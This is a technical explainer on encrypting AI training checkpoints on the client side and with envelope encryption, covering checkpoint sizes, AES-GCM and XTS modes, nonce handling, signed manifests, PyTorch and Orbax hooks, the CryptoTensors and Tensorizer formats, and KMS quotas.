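# Client-side and envelope encryption of AI training checkpoints

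## What a training checkpoint is and where it can be encrypted

A training checkpoint is a saved copy of the complete state of a machine-learning training run, including the model's weights, the internal state of the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), and the bookkeeping needed to resume from the same step. Large runs write checkpoints at regular intervals to storage that many machines share. Because the files contain the weights, anyone who can read them has the model. With client-side encryption, the machine that produces the checkpoint encrypts it before sending it to storage, so the storage system receives only ciphertext, which is unreadable without the key. Envelope encryption is a common way to manage the keys. One key encrypts the checkpoint, and a second key, held by a separate key management service (KMS), encrypts the first.

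Checkpoints exist because large clusters fail often. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Meta's 54-day training of its Llama 3 model had 466 interruptions, of which 419 were unexpected failures. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, built a failure model on the same run and calculated that a cluster of 16,000 accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) should save a checkpoint every 9.3 minutes, and a cluster of 100,000 every 1.5 minutes. Laboratories may well save less often than these modelled targets. Red Hat's *Configuring model checkpointing for distributed training with Kubeflow Trainer V2*, the manual for one commercial training platform, states that every checkpoint the software uploads to object storage stays there until the user removes it. A long run can therefore leave many complete copies of the model behind if nobody deletes them.

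### Why a checkpoint is seven times the size of the weights

Large language models usually train in mixed precision. The bulk of the calculation uses 16-bit numbers, which are fast, while a 32-bit master copy of the weights absorbs the small updates that 16 bits would round away. Adam, the usual optimizer, also keeps two running averages for every parameter: one of recent gradients (the corrections that each training step computes) and one of their squares. These are the first and second moments, and both take 32 bits. Per parameter, the checkpoint then holds

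2 (working weight) + 4 (master copy) + 4 (first moment) + 4 (second moment) = 14 bytes.

Han and colleagues give the same total, as 2 bytes plus 12. The training job itself needs somewhat more memory. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) counts up to 16 bytes per parameter because it includes 2 bytes for the gradients. The checkpoint doesn't need to include gradients, since training recomputes them at every step.

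Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMTailor*, put the full checkpoint at at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. Leaving out the optimizer state would therefore shrink the file by at least six sevenths, but they warn that resuming training without the optimizer's moments can cause large spikes or noisy updates.

Measured file sizes are close to what the formula predicts. For a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 GB of 16-bit weights, 82 GB of 32-bit optimizer data, and about 40 MB of bookkeeping such as configuration and random seeds. For 70 billion parameters, the formula gives 980 GB, the same figure given in *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). MLCommons lists 912 GB for a model of that size but does not state whether it uses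 decimal or binary gigabytes. The two figures probably describe the same number of bytes, since 912 binary gigabytes (of 2^30 bytes each) equal 979 decimal ones.

The fourteen-byte figure applies to this recipe, and other recipes need less. In *FlashOptim*, Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues (2026) store the moments in 8 bits and the master weights more compactly, and report checkpoints less than half the usual size. Training this way can halve the encryption work estimated below.

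No single machine holds the whole state of a large model, so each process writes its own part, called a shard. The 7-billion-parameter checkpoint that Maurya and colleagues examined consisted of 156 separate files. Sun and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which the optimizer state stays in shards while the 16-bit weights go into one consolidated file, ready for use. Encrypting only the consolidated file does not protect the model, because the optimizer shards contain the 32-bit master copy of the weights, which is the same model at higher precision. Of the 14 bytes stored per parameter, two are weights in the consolidated file and four are weights in the optimizer shards, so the simplest rule is to encrypt every file.

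### A worked example: 14 TB in 60 seconds

The computing power needed for encryption depends on how many bytes each machine has to process per second. As a running example, a model with 1 trillion parameters has a 14 TB checkpoint at 14 bytes per parameter. To save it in 60 seconds, the cluster must write 233 GB/s in total. The load on each node (one server, typically with several accelerators) depends on how many nodes share the writing.

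| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes that write | 1,024 | 64 |
| Data per node | 13.7 GB | 219 GB |
| Rate per node | 0.23 GB/s | 3.6 GB/s |

All of these numbers are calculated. Case A is a large cluster in which every node writes its share of the checkpoint. Case B is a much smaller cluster, or a large one in which only one node in sixteen writes. One node in sixteen can be enough because data-parallel training keeps several identical replicas of the model, and the checkpoint needs only one. The total is the same in both cases, but each writing node in case B must encrypt sixteen times as much in the same minute.

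The size is realistic. MLCommons gives 15 TB for the "1T" model in its checkpoint benchmark, including 13.2 TB of optimizer state. *The MLPerf Storage Benchmark and Lustre* (Wilson and De Salvador, 2026) has a later table that lists 18 TB for the model with that label. The label may be approximate, since StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* describes the largest model in the newest round as having 1.25 trillion parameters, for which the 14-byte formula gives 17.5 TB. The benchmark assigns 1,024 processes to the "1T" model, which would fill 128 nodes at eight processes per node. That node count is between those of the two cases.

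Sixty seconds is a lenient target if training has to pause for the whole save. MLCommons wants saving to take no more than 5 percent of the time, which allows 28 seconds per checkpoint on 16,000 accelerators and 4.4 seconds on 100,000. Many systems avoid this limit by writing the checkpoint in the background while training continues.

Storage on the Aurora supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory can take in 233 GB/s, judging by ALCF's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI*, a report from the laboratory's own computing facility. Lustre, a parallel file system that spreads files over many servers, sustained 400 to 600 GB/s there, and the object store DAOS came close to 1 TB/s for writes. Cloud object storage is slower so far. StorageReview reports that NVIDIA's AIStore entries in the latest benchmark round peaked at 133.3 GiB/s for checkpoint writes.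 At that rate, writing the 14 TB would take about 98 seconds.

### Ciphers and keys

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. It is the only practical choice for terabytes of data, and the cipher is nearly always AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), which encrypts data in 16-byte blocks. A mode of operation is the rule for applying AES to data longer than one block. Two modes matter for checkpoints, AES-GCM and AES-XTS, and only AES-GCM lets the reader detect tampering.

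Encryption alone hides data but does not prove that the data is unaltered. Authenticated encryption does both by adding a short tag, computed with the key, so that decryption fails if anyone has changed the ciphertext. *Authentication for Confidentiality Modes*, from the US standards institute NIST, recommends such integrated modes as the default wherever feasible and would limit unauthenticated encryption to applications that cannot tolerate any increase in data size.

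AES-GCM (Galois/Counter Mode) is the commonly used authenticated mode. It takes a key and an initialization vector, which is usually 96 bits long and must never repeat under the same key. It returns ciphertext the same length as the plaintext, plus a tag of up to 16 bytes. Even one tag per mebibyte would add only about 0.0015 percent to the size of a checkpoint.

AES-XTS was made for disks, whose sectors have no spare room for an authentication tag. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2010) explains that the designers therefore chose encryption without data expansion and gave up authentication. It approves the mode for storage devices, in data units of at most 2^20 AES blocks (16 MiB), and notes that the mode was not designed for data in transit. BitLocker, VeraCrypt, Cryptsetup and self-encrypting drives that follow the Opal standard all use XTS, according to *XTS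 mode revisited* (Brož and Sedláček, 2025), which also finds that developers still misunderstand its limits. For a checkpoint, the main limit is that XTS does not detect tampering. If someone with write access to the storage alters one 16-byte block of ciphertext, it decrypts to 16 bytes of noise without reporting an error. That block might hold eight 16-bit weights, and unless some other check catches the damage, the run resumes with the corrupted weights.

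NIST is revising both standards. For GCM, its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) drops tags shorter than 96 bits and proposes a variant with wider blocks, but there was no draft text as of June. NIST released a draft for XTS in September with its *XTS-AES Mode on Storage Devices* (2026). The draft clarifies the limits on data units and key scope (the amount of data one key may cover) and is open for comment until October 16, 2026. Neither revision is a reason to delay encrypting checkpoints.

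The data key encrypts the checkpoint itself. It is 32 bytes long for AES-256 and must be kept as long as the checkpoint is. The wrapping key encrypts only data keys and normally never leaves the KMS. A training job can therefore store the encrypted data key next to the checkpoint, since it is useless to anyone without permission to decrypt it through the KMS. Replacing a wrapping key also takes little computation, because the KMS re-encrypts only the 32-byte data key and the 14 TB checkpoint stays unchanged.

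### The path from GPU to disk

A checkpoint starts in GPU memory and first moves to the node's main memory over PCIe, the link between the processor and its devices. Maurya and colleagues put the speed of that link at 25 GB/s or more, so a single link would need around 9 seconds to move the 219 GB of a case B node. Several GPUs may have to share it. In main memory, the training software converts the data to file format, which took about 22 percent of the checkpoint time when they measured PyTorch's standard save function. Main memory is the first convenient place to encrypt, because the CPU can access the whole shard and the data has not yet left the machine.

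Training systems often make extra copies of a checkpoint before it reaches shared storage. In the object-storage mode that Red Hat documents, each node saves to its own local disk, then a background thread uploads the files. TierCheck, a system by Han and colleagues, also places data in a neighbouring machine's memory so that the run can recover quickly if a node fails. Encrypting the files only during upload leaves these earlier copies readable.

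The data then travels over the network. Duan and colleagues describe clusters with a backend network for the heavy traffic between GPUs and a frontend network for storage traffic, job management and model inference. Checkpoints use the frontend, which more systems have reason to access. Transport encryption such as TLS protects them from eavesdroppers in transit, but it ends at the storage service, which receives readable data.

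Checkpoints are written to a distributed file system or an object store. Meta uses its Tectonic file system, ByteDance uses HDFS, and many others use object stores such as Ceph. These systems all store the data on drives. Encryption can happen at any of these points, and where it happens determines who still handles readable weights.

| Where encryption happens | Who can still read the checkpoint | Who gets only ciphertext |
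|---|---|---|
| In the training process | Whoever controls the training node | Local disk, neighbouring nodes, network, storage service, drives |
| In the file-system or object-storage client on the node | The same, plus whoever reaches a local or neighbouring copy made earlier | Network, storage service, drives |
| On the network link only | Whoever controls the node or the storage service | Eavesdroppers on the link |
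| In the storage service | Whoever controls the node or the storage service | Drives |
| In the drive | Whoever controls the node, the storage service or the server that holds the drive | A thief with a powered-down drive |

The first two rows are client-side encryption. The table's entries hold only if the keys stay on the node or in a KMS outside the storage operator's control. A storage administrator who can also obtain the keys can read the checkpoint.

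### What encryption in the storage system covers

Drives and storage services commonly offer their own encryption. According to the drive maker Samsung, a self-encrypting drive blocks access until it receives the right key, and locks itself when it loses power. Someone who steals such a drive, or buys it second-hand after careless disposal, cannot read the data on it. Server-side encryption, in which the storage service encrypts data after receiving it in readable form, gives the same protection regardless of the drive model.

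Drive encryption and encryption by the storage service both leave checkpoints exposed while the system is running. A running drive is unlocked and returns readable data to its server. A storage service that encrypts data on arrival decrypts it for every request that passes its access checks. An administrator who can change those checks, or an intruder who has taken over the service, can therefore read the checkpoints. *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2026), a NIST draft, lists theft or improper disposal of media and compromise of the storage platform as separate threats. Drive encryption addresses theft and improper disposal but does very little against a compromised platform.

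Stealing credentials is a more common way to get access to checkpoints. On Red Hat's platform, the training software receives its object-storage credentials as environment variables, which other code in the same container can usually read. With server-side encryption alone, a thief who copies these credentials can download readable checkpoints from any machine that can reach the storage. If the checkpoints are encrypted client-side, the thief gets ciphertext and still needs the data key to read it.

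Client-side encryption has drawbacks besides the computing time it takes. Storage systems can't save space by compressing or deduplicating encrypted checkpoints, and a checkpoint is lost if its key is lost. Client-side encryption also doesn't protect against an intruder on the training node, because the weights must be unencrypted for the GPUs to use them in training.

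## Encrypting checkpoint files inside the training job

When the training process encrypts its own shard of the checkpoint, the training software has to handle keys, file layout and integrity checks. Encryption starts after the shard is copied from GPU to main memory. *Orbax* (Gaffney, Li et al., 2026), which describes Google's checkpointing library for the JAX framework, explains that training has to wait for this copy anyway, because the weights must not change during the write. A background thread can then encrypt and write the shard.

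### One shard, step by step

This example uses the 13.7 GB shard of a case A node. The 4 MiB chunk size is a reasonable choice, not a standard.

1. The process gets a fresh data key for this shard and this save, along with its wrapped copy.
2. It cuts the shard into 4 MiB chunks, about 3,260 in all.
3. It gives each chunk its own nonce, which is another name for GCM's initialization vector. With a fresh key for every shard, the chunk number can serve as the nonce.
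4. It puts together the chunk's associated data, which GCM authenticates but does not encrypt. This consists of the run's identifier, the training step, the shard number, the chunk number and the total number of chunks.
5. It runs AES-GCM on the chunk, which produces the ciphertext and a tag.
6. It writes the ciphertext to the shard file and the tags to a small table, either at the end of the file or beside it.

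The process doesn't need to store the associated data, because the reader supplies it. To load chunk 41 of shard 7 from step 12,000, a job passes those numbers to the decryption function, and the tag does not match if the stored chunk was encrypted with different ones. The numbers have to come from the job's own request rather than the file, because an attacker who substitutes another chunk could copy its numbers into the file too.

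At 16 bytes each, 3,260 tags take 52 KB. A design that uses random nonces must also store them, which adds 39 KB at 12 bytes each.

Reusing a nonce with the same key is the most serious mistake in this procedure. GCM uses the key and nonce to generate a stream of pseudorandom bytes, then combines that stream with the data by exclusive-or. Two chunks encrypted with the same key and nonce share the same stream, so combining their ciphertexts cancels it out and leaves the exclusive-or of the two plaintexts. Reuse can also expose the secret value used to compute the authentication tags, which allows forgeries. A training job can easily repeat nonces if it keeps one key for the whole run and builds each nonce from the step, shard and chunk numbers. For example, if the job saves step 12,000 and the team then rewinds to step 11,000 because training has become unstable, the job will reuse the same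 nonces when it saves step 12,000 again with different weights. Using a new key for every save prevents this.

### Which attacks this stops

The attacker here can write to the storage but has no keys.

| Change to the stored files | What catches it |
|---|---|
| Altering bytes inside a chunk | The chunk's tag |
| Reordering the chunks of a shard | The chunk number in the associated data |
| Inserting a chunk from another shard with the same key | The shard number |
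| Cutting chunks off the end of a shard | The total number of chunks |
| Replacing a shard and its wrapped key with an older version of both | The step number |
| Removing the newest checkpoint so that the job resumes from an older one | A signed manifest and a record outside the storage |

Associated data is needed even when each shard has a fresh key. A chunk from another shard won't decrypt under the wrong key, but the wrapped key is stored next to the shard, and an attacker can move the two together. The KMS then unwraps the old key, every tag is correct, and only the step number reveals that the shard is out of date. Truncation needs its own protection because each remaining chunk is genuine and in the right place.

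A manifest is a small file that lists every file of a checkpoint with its size and cryptographic hash, along with the run and step. One process signs it after all the others have finished writing. In the PyTorch and Orbax checkpoint libraries, one process already collects the index of all shards at the end of a save, and can sign the manifest then. The manifest proves that the shards belong together and that none is missing.

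The signature does not prove that the checkpoint is the newest. Many jobs restart from whatever the storage lists as the latest step. If an attacker deletes the last three days of checkpoints, the latest one left still has a genuine manifest with a valid signature, and the job resumes from it. This wastes three days of computing and may also bring back a state that the team had abandoned. The job therefore needs to record the latest step number, or the hash of the latest manifest, somewhere the attacker cannot write, such as the job scheduler's database, and check the checkpoint against that record at every restart.

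Signing also protects against forgery by people who can read the checkpoint. Because data keys are symmetric, anyone who can decrypt a shard can use its key to produce chunks that pass every check. An evaluation team with read access could therefore forge a checkpoint, but it can't forge the manifest without the separate signing key. The manifest should list hashes of the files, even though hashing requires another pass over the data. GCM tags aren't sufficient because someone who knows the data key can construct a different ciphertext with the same tag.

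### How much one key can encrypt

NIST's standard for GCM, SP 800-38D (Dworkin, 2007), limits a single encryption call to 2^39 − 256 bits, which is 32 bytes short of 64 GiB. The limit comes from the 32-bit counter that GCM uses to number the 16-byte blocks within a call. If the counter wrapped around, the pseudorandom stream would repeat. Not every library can be relied on to enforce the limit, since GnuTLS needed a patch to do so, *cipher: limit plaintext length supplied to AES-GCM*.

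In decimal units, the limit is 68.7 GB. Case A's 13.7 GB shard is well below it. Case B's 219 GB, written as one file in one call, is more than three times the limit, but if the eight processes on the node each write their own 27 GB file, every file fits. Encrypting 27 GB in one call is still a bad idea because the tag covers the whole file, so the reader must either hold back all 27 GB until the check finishes or pass on unverified data.

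NIST also limits each key to 2^32 encryption calls, about 4.3 billion, when the nonces are random. At that limit, the chance that any two nonces match is only about one in nine billion. A 14 TB checkpoint in 4 MiB chunks needs 3.3 million calls, so a run that used one key throughout would reach the limit after about 1,290 checkpoints. At the 9.3-minute interval that MLCommons calculated for 16,000 accelerators, that takes a little over eight days. With 64 KiB chunks, the run would reach the limit after only 20 checkpoints.

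Using a fresh key for each checkpoint, even one shared by all nodes, takes up less than 0.1 percent of the allowance. AWS's key management service applies the same idea by deriving a new key for every encryption. NIST has asked for comments on whether to endorse such a method in the revised standard. If nodes share a key and generate nonces from a counter rather than at random, each node must include its own number in the nonce, or they will all start from the same value.

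### Chunks and partial reads

Loading often requires only part of a file. An evaluation job may want the weights without the optimizer state, and a run that resumes on a different number of GPUs divides the tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up the model) differently. If one tag covers the whole file, the reader has to fetch and check all of it. If each chunk has its own tag, the reader fetches only the chunks that overlap the range it needs. A 100 MiB slice of a 27 GB file spans at most 26 chunks, or 104 MiB. Keeping the tags in a separate table also makes chunks easy to locate, since chunk 500 starts at 500 × 4 MiB, just as it would in the unencrypted file.

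Smaller chunks waste less on short reads but need more calls and more tags. With 64 KiB chunks, the case A shard would have about 209,000 tags, which take only 3.3 MB, so storage space is not a reason to prefer larger chunks. Independent chunks also let several processor cores work on one shard at once, each with a buffer of only a few megabytes.

### What PyTorch and Orbax offer

PyTorch's Distributed Checkpoint (DCP), which saves and loads models from many processes in parallel, has a hook suited to encryption. PyTorch's source file *torch / distributed / checkpoint / _extension.py* defines it as a "stream transform", a class with one method that processes bytes on their way to storage and another that reverses the change. In a code comment, the developers give compression and encryption as examples and advise working in chunks. PyTorch comes with only Zstandard compression, so users have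 to write the encryption themselves. The developers label the whole file experimental. The manual page, PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022), last updated in July 2026, still lists the hook as a parameter.

PyTorch's *Source code for torch.distributed.checkpoint.filesystem*, from version 2.7, shows that DCP applies the hook's transform separately to each item, usually a tensor or a piece of one, and records the item's position and length in an index. A process can therefore decrypt the items it needs and skip the rest. If a process needs only part of an item, DCP loads the whole item and then cuts out that part. It does this even without encryption, so encryption doesn't make partial reads much worse.

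The transform receives only the output stream, not the tensor's name or position. The job can pass in the run and step when it creates the transform for a save, but it has no straightforward way to bind each item's identity. A custom storage writer, which DCP also supports, has access to that information but takes more work to write. In version 2.7, tensors saved in the Safetensors format bypass the hook and reach storage unencrypted, even if the user has configured an encryption transform.

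The index is a more serious weakness. DCP writes it to the `.metadata` file without using the hook and reads it back with Python's pickle module, which can run arbitrary code when it loads a malicious file. An attacker who replaces the index can therefore run code on the training node, which holds the keys and unencrypted weights, before DCP decrypts any tensors. The job has to check the manifest's signature and the hash of the index before it calls DCP's loader.

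Compression shows how much time the hook can add to saving a checkpoint. PyTorch and IBM tested it on one node with eight A100 GPUs, using models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Zstandard made the checkpoints 22 percent smaller. Saving took 8 to 10 percent longer with eight threads per process, and 57 to 65 percent longer with one. Encryption takes a different amount of time per byte, so these percentages don't apply to it, but using several threads would probably help there too.

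The result also suggests that compressing before encrypting can recover the space savings that the storage system can't get from encrypted files. Doing both in a single transform is safer than giving DCP a list of two, because version 2.7 appears to undo the transforms in the wrong order. When saving, it applies the last transform in the list first, and when loading, it appears to use that same order instead of reversing it.

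Orbax has a more general hook that lets users write their own handler for any part of a checkpoint, with its own save and load methods. Gaffney and colleagues present this as a way to support custom objects such as dataset iterators, and encryption would fit the same interface. But the large arrays most need encrypting, and a custom handler for them has to replace or wrap the code that makes Orbax fast. Orbax's *ocp.v1.options module* includes a switch for compressing arrays. Leaving it on for arrays that a handler has already encrypted would take time without making them smaller. As with DCP, the manifest has to cover the index files, which describe where each array is.

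### CryptoTensors

A ready-made encrypted format saves developers from designing their own. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends Safetensors, a common file format for model weights. A Safetensors file starts with a readable header that lists each tensor's name, shape, data type and position, and the raw tensor data follows. CryptoTensors encrypts each tensor with its own data key and nonce. It stores the wrapped keys, nonces and tags in the header, together with rules about who may obtain the keys, and digitally signs the whole header.

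Because the header holds all the additions, every encrypted tensor stays at the same position as in the original file. Software can find and decrypt one tensor without reading the others. Tensor names and shapes remain readable, so the file still reveals the model's architecture. An ordinary Safetensors loader can still open the file, but it returns the ciphertext as if it were weights, so a job that loads a checkpoint this way by mistake could start training from noise.

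The signed header provides most of the protection that associated data provides in the chunked scheme. It ties each tag to a named tensor at a fixed position, so altered, swapped and truncated tensors all fail the check. An older file with a valid signature still passes, and the job needs an outside record to detect it. Each tensor is encrypted in a single GCM call, so reading a slice requires decrypting the whole tensor.

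Zhu and colleagues designed the format for distributing finished models, and they tested it on one server with 512 GB of memory and a hard disk, not on a training cluster. They used six Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, and they ran each test 20 times. The table gives their times in seconds, first for plain Safetensors and then for the encrypted format. NumPy is a Python library for arrays.

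| Model | Saving to disk, PyTorch | Loading, NumPy | Loading, PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.1 → 3.4 | 0.9 → 2.0 | 0.06 → 2.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 → 8.8 | 2.5 → 5.4 | 0.09 → 5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.5 → 18.3 | 5.0 → 11.7 | 0.16 → 12.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.2 → 37.7 | 10.5 → 24.4 | 0.40 → 24.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.3 → 70.2 | 18.8 → 42.7 | 0.77 → 43.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.9 → 150.4 | 41.4 → 95.0 | 1.57 → 95.3 |

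Saving to disk or to a memory buffer took about 62 percent longer on average. For PyTorch saves to disk alone, the average from the table is 73 percent, and the largest model took almost twice as long.

Most of this overhead comes from copying memory. For one tensor of about 300 MiB, encryption added 0.21 seconds to the save, with 78 percent of that time spent on memory copying and 22 percent on the encryption itself. The library duplicates each tensor so that it can encrypt the duplicate and leave the original unchanged. A checkpoint writer that already has its own copy in main memory, as background saving requires, could encrypt that copy directly. The encryption step took 0.046 seconds, or about 6.8 GB/s, which is nearly twice the rate that a case B node needs.

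The duplicate also raised peak memory use by about half when saving to disk. On a node that already holds 219 GB of checkpoint data, a similar increase could be a bigger problem than the extra time. Encrypting in small chunks avoids this increase.

The hard disk probably had little influence on these results. Saving the 32-billion-parameter model without encryption took 77 seconds for 61 GiB, or about 0.85 GB/s, which is several times faster than a single 7,200-rpm disk can write. The operating system was most likely holding the data in memory. On slower storage, the same number of seconds added by encryption would be a smaller percentage of the total save time.

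With NumPy, encrypted files took about 126 percent longer to load than plain ones. Zhu and colleagues report about 5,800 percent for PyTorch, but this mostly reflects an unusually fast baseline. Plain Safetensors maps the file into memory, so PyTorch can use the data without copying it. The test read every tensor, but the baseline loaded 61 GiB in 1.57 seconds, which is possible only if the data was already in memory. Encrypted loads took almost the same time in both frameworks. For the 300 MiB tensor, decryption took about 14 percent of the PyTorch loading time, and copying and conversion to Python objects took nearly all the rest.

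Replacing the loader in complete inference software had a similar effect. The time to load the largest model rose from 21 to 108 seconds in Hugging Face Transformers and from 8 to 112 seconds in vLLM, a program for serving models. Once loaded, the model generated text at nearly the same speed as before.

CryptoTensors can also encrypt only some of the tensors. Encrypting a random 10 percent of them in the 8-billion-parameter model added about 5 percent to the saving time. Zhu and colleagues suggest that users could encrypt only the proprietary or fine-tuned parts, which makes sense for a fine-tuned model whose other weights are already public. Encrypting only 10 percent is a poor choice for a model trained from scratch, because the rest stays readable and an attacker might use it to rebuild more of the model. The experiment measured time and memory, but not how much an attacker could rebuild.

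### Tensorizer

Tensorizer is an older alternative with its own file format, which the GPU cloud company CoreWeave designed to load models quickly from web servers and object storage. According to CoreWeave's documentation, *tensorizer 2.12.1* (2026), it encrypts tensor weights with the libsodium cryptography library but, like CryptoTensors, leaves names, shapes and number types readable. CoreWeave calls the encryption fast, but the benchmark it describes compares loading modes and raw network speed, so it doesn't show how much encryption slows loading.

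Tensorizer's key handling is simpler than CryptoTensors' and leaves more to the user. Its quick example generates one random key and writes it to an ordinary local file. A training job should wrap that key before storing it anywhere near the checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues, who are promoting a competing format, describe Tensorizer's key management as limited. CoreWeave refers users to a separate guide for safety warnings, and anyone who needs protection against reordered or truncated data should check it first.

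Tensorizer stores only tensors, but a checkpoint also contains bookkeeping. A compatibility layer lets Tensorizer replace PyTorch's normal save function by writing one file for the tensors and another for everything else. The encryption covers only the weights. The second file is an ordinary pickle, and the layer does not work with the PyTorch setting that restricts what a pickle may load. As with DCP's index, the job should verify a signed hash of the pickle file before opening it.

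## Envelope encryption and key management services

In envelope encryption, a key management service (KMS) encrypts the data key so that the training job can store it beside the checkpoint. The team has to choose how many data keys a run uses and how often the job calls the KMS, because a large job can make thousands of calls in the same second.

### Wrapping and unwrapping a data key

AWS's *GenerateDataKey* documents the call that starts the process in Amazon's cloud. For a checkpoint shard, the steps are:

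1. The job authenticates to the KMS, usually with a short-lived credential that the cloud platform issues to the node, and names a wrapping key.
2. The KMS checks that this identity may use the wrapping key. It then generates a random data key and returns two copies, one readable and one encrypted with the wrapping key.
3. The job encrypts the shard with the readable copy and erases that copy from memory.
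4. The job stores the wrapped copy with the shard.

To read the shard, a job sends the wrapped copy of the data key to the KMS in one Decrypt call, receives the plaintext key, decrypts the shard and erases the plaintext key. The KMS keeps no record of the data keys, as AWS's *Generate data keys* explains, so if every wrapped copy is lost, AWS can't recover the checkpoint. Spare copies need very little storage. The wrapped key in AWS's sample response is 167 bytes long, so 8,192 keys of that size take up 1.4 MB.

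A job can also generate the data key itself and use the KMS only to wrap it, as Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* recommends. The key's strength then depends on the node's random number generator.

Saving and loading checkpoints require different permissions. On AWS, a job that may call GenerateDataKey but not Decrypt can write new checkpoints but can't unwrap the keys of old ones, so an intruder who steals its credentials can't use them to open the run's earlier checkpoints. However, a job needs the decrypted key to resume from a checkpoint, and large jobs restart often. Llama 3's training was interrupted about every three hours, which would make approving each restart by hand impractical. A separate launcher could hold the Decrypt permission and pass the key to the job when it restarts.

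The checkpoint never passes through the KMS. AWS limits a symmetric encryption call to 4,096 bytes, so a 14 TB checkpoint would need 3.4 billion calls. At 100,000 calls per second, the highest default rate in AWS's *Request quotas*, that would take nine and a half hours. Yandex Cloud's *Envelope encryption* gives a limit of 32 KB per call, but says that larger volumes put more load on the service and take time to transfer in both directions. Sending the checkpoint would also give the KMS operator the unencrypted weights.

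### Encryption context

When a job requests a data key, it can supply an encryption context, which is a set of labels such as the run's name and the training step. The KMS binds these labels to the wrapped key and unwraps the key only if the request contains exactly the same labels, with matching case. The labels work like the associated data of an encrypted chunk, except that the KMS checks them before the job has any key.

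A restarting job sends the step number it expects as part of the context, so the KMS will not unwrap the old key if an attacker has replaced a shard and its wrapped key with an older pair. As with associated data, the job must not take that number from the stored files.

Labels can also restrict access. According to AWS's *Encryption context*, an administrator can write a policy that allows unwrapping only when the request carries a particular label. This could let an evaluation team decrypt one run's checkpoints but not those of other runs that use the same wrapping key.

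AWS writes the labels to its audit log in readable form, so they shouldn't contain anything confidential, such as the code name of an unreleased model. AWS suggests using part of the file path as a label, but unwrapping then fails if someone renames or moves the file. Checkpoints often move from a local disk to shared storage and later to an archive, so better labels are the run, step and shard number, which stay the same when the file moves.

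Azure also supports context, but only with some wrapping methods. RSA Conference describes how applications can supply it when they use AES-GCM. Microsoft also lists AES-KW, a mode made for wrapping keys, among the options for its Managed HSM service. AES-KW has no input for context, so a team that chooses it has to rely only on the chunks' associated data.

### How much one data key should cover

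A data key can cover a whole run, one checkpoint, one shard or one tensor. The table's figures are for an assumed 8,192 processes, each writing one shard of the 14 TB checkpoint. The tensor row also uses an illustrative figure of 100 tensors or pieces of tensors saved per process.

| One data key per | New keys per save | What a leaked key exposes | How finely the team can limit access |
|---|---|---|---|
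| Run | None after the first | Every checkpoint of the run | The whole run, including later checkpoints |
| Checkpoint | 1 | One complete checkpoint | One checkpoint at a time |
| Shard | 8,192 | 1.7 GB of one checkpoint | One shard at a time |
| Tensor | 819,200 | One tensor or a piece of one | One tensor at a time |

Using a single key for the whole run is the weakest choice. Anyone who obtains the key once can read everything the run saves afterwards, and the job has to track nonces across rewinds and stay within GCM's limit on calls per key.

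Using a separate key for each checkpoint avoids these problems, but it limits the damage from a leaked key less than it appears from the table. Checkpoints from the end of a run hold nearly the same model, so a thief with the key to one gains little from the others. The main benefit is that a key leaked early in training doesn't decrypt the finished model. Google Cloud also advises generating a new data key for every write, and notes that data keys then need no rotation.

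Using a separate data key for each shard limits the damage if a key leaks from one node. It doesn't help if someone steals permission to use the KMS, because that permission unwraps all 8,192 keys. The one practical use of a separate key for each tensor is to give an evaluation team the 16-bit weights without the optimizer state, but two keys per checkpoint, one for the weights and one for the rest, do this with far fewer KMS calls.

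### 8,192 processes calling at once

Case A has 1,024 nodes, each running eight processes. With one data key per process, each save begins with 8,192 calls, nearly all at once because the processes save at the same training step. The next table compares this burst with the providers' default limits. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that holds keys.

| Service and type of wrapping key | Published rate | What 8,192 calls take |
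|---|---|---|
| AWS, three regions with the highest quota | 100,000 per second | 8% of one second's quota |
| AWS, six other large regions | 20,000 per second | 41% of one second's quota |
| AWS, remaining regions | 10,000 per second | 82% of one second's quota |
| AWS, custom key store | 1,800 per second | 4.6 seconds |
| Google Cloud, software key | 60,000 per minute | 14% of one minute's quota |
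| Google Cloud, HSM key | 30,000 per minute | 27% of one minute's quota |
| Google Cloud, external key | 100 per second | 82 seconds |
| Azure vault, 2,048-bit RSA software key | 4,000 per 10 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| Azure vault, 2,048-bit RSA HSM key | 2,000 per 10 seconds | About 40 seconds |
| Azure Managed HSM, 256-bit AES key | About 2,100 per second | 3.9 seconds |

The right-hand column is calculated. The Google rates are also calculated, because Google has counted usage in tokens since February 2026, and each symmetric call uses 100 tokens, according to Google Cloud's *Quotas*. The Azure vault rates are Microsoft's limits for each vault. Managed HSM has no such limit, and its rate comes from Microsoft's tests with a single key and only one of the service's three partitions available. It may be up to three times as fast with all three.

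Ordinary AWS and Google keys can handle the burst. Warnings that a large job will overload the KMS may date from before July 2024, when AWS doubled its quotas (AWS, 2024). Google also lets most requests exceed the quota when it has spare capacity. In smaller AWS regions, where the burst uses 82 percent of the quota, there is still little room, because everything else in the same account and region shares that quota, including storage services that call the KMS on the customer's behalf.

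Key requests are much slower when customers keep their wrapping keys in their own HSM cluster or outside the cloud provider. AWS supports both arrangements through custom key stores, which have a request limit that customers can't raise. Google strictly enforces its limit for external keys. The key requests alone would take 82 seconds, longer than the 60 seconds allowed for the whole save.

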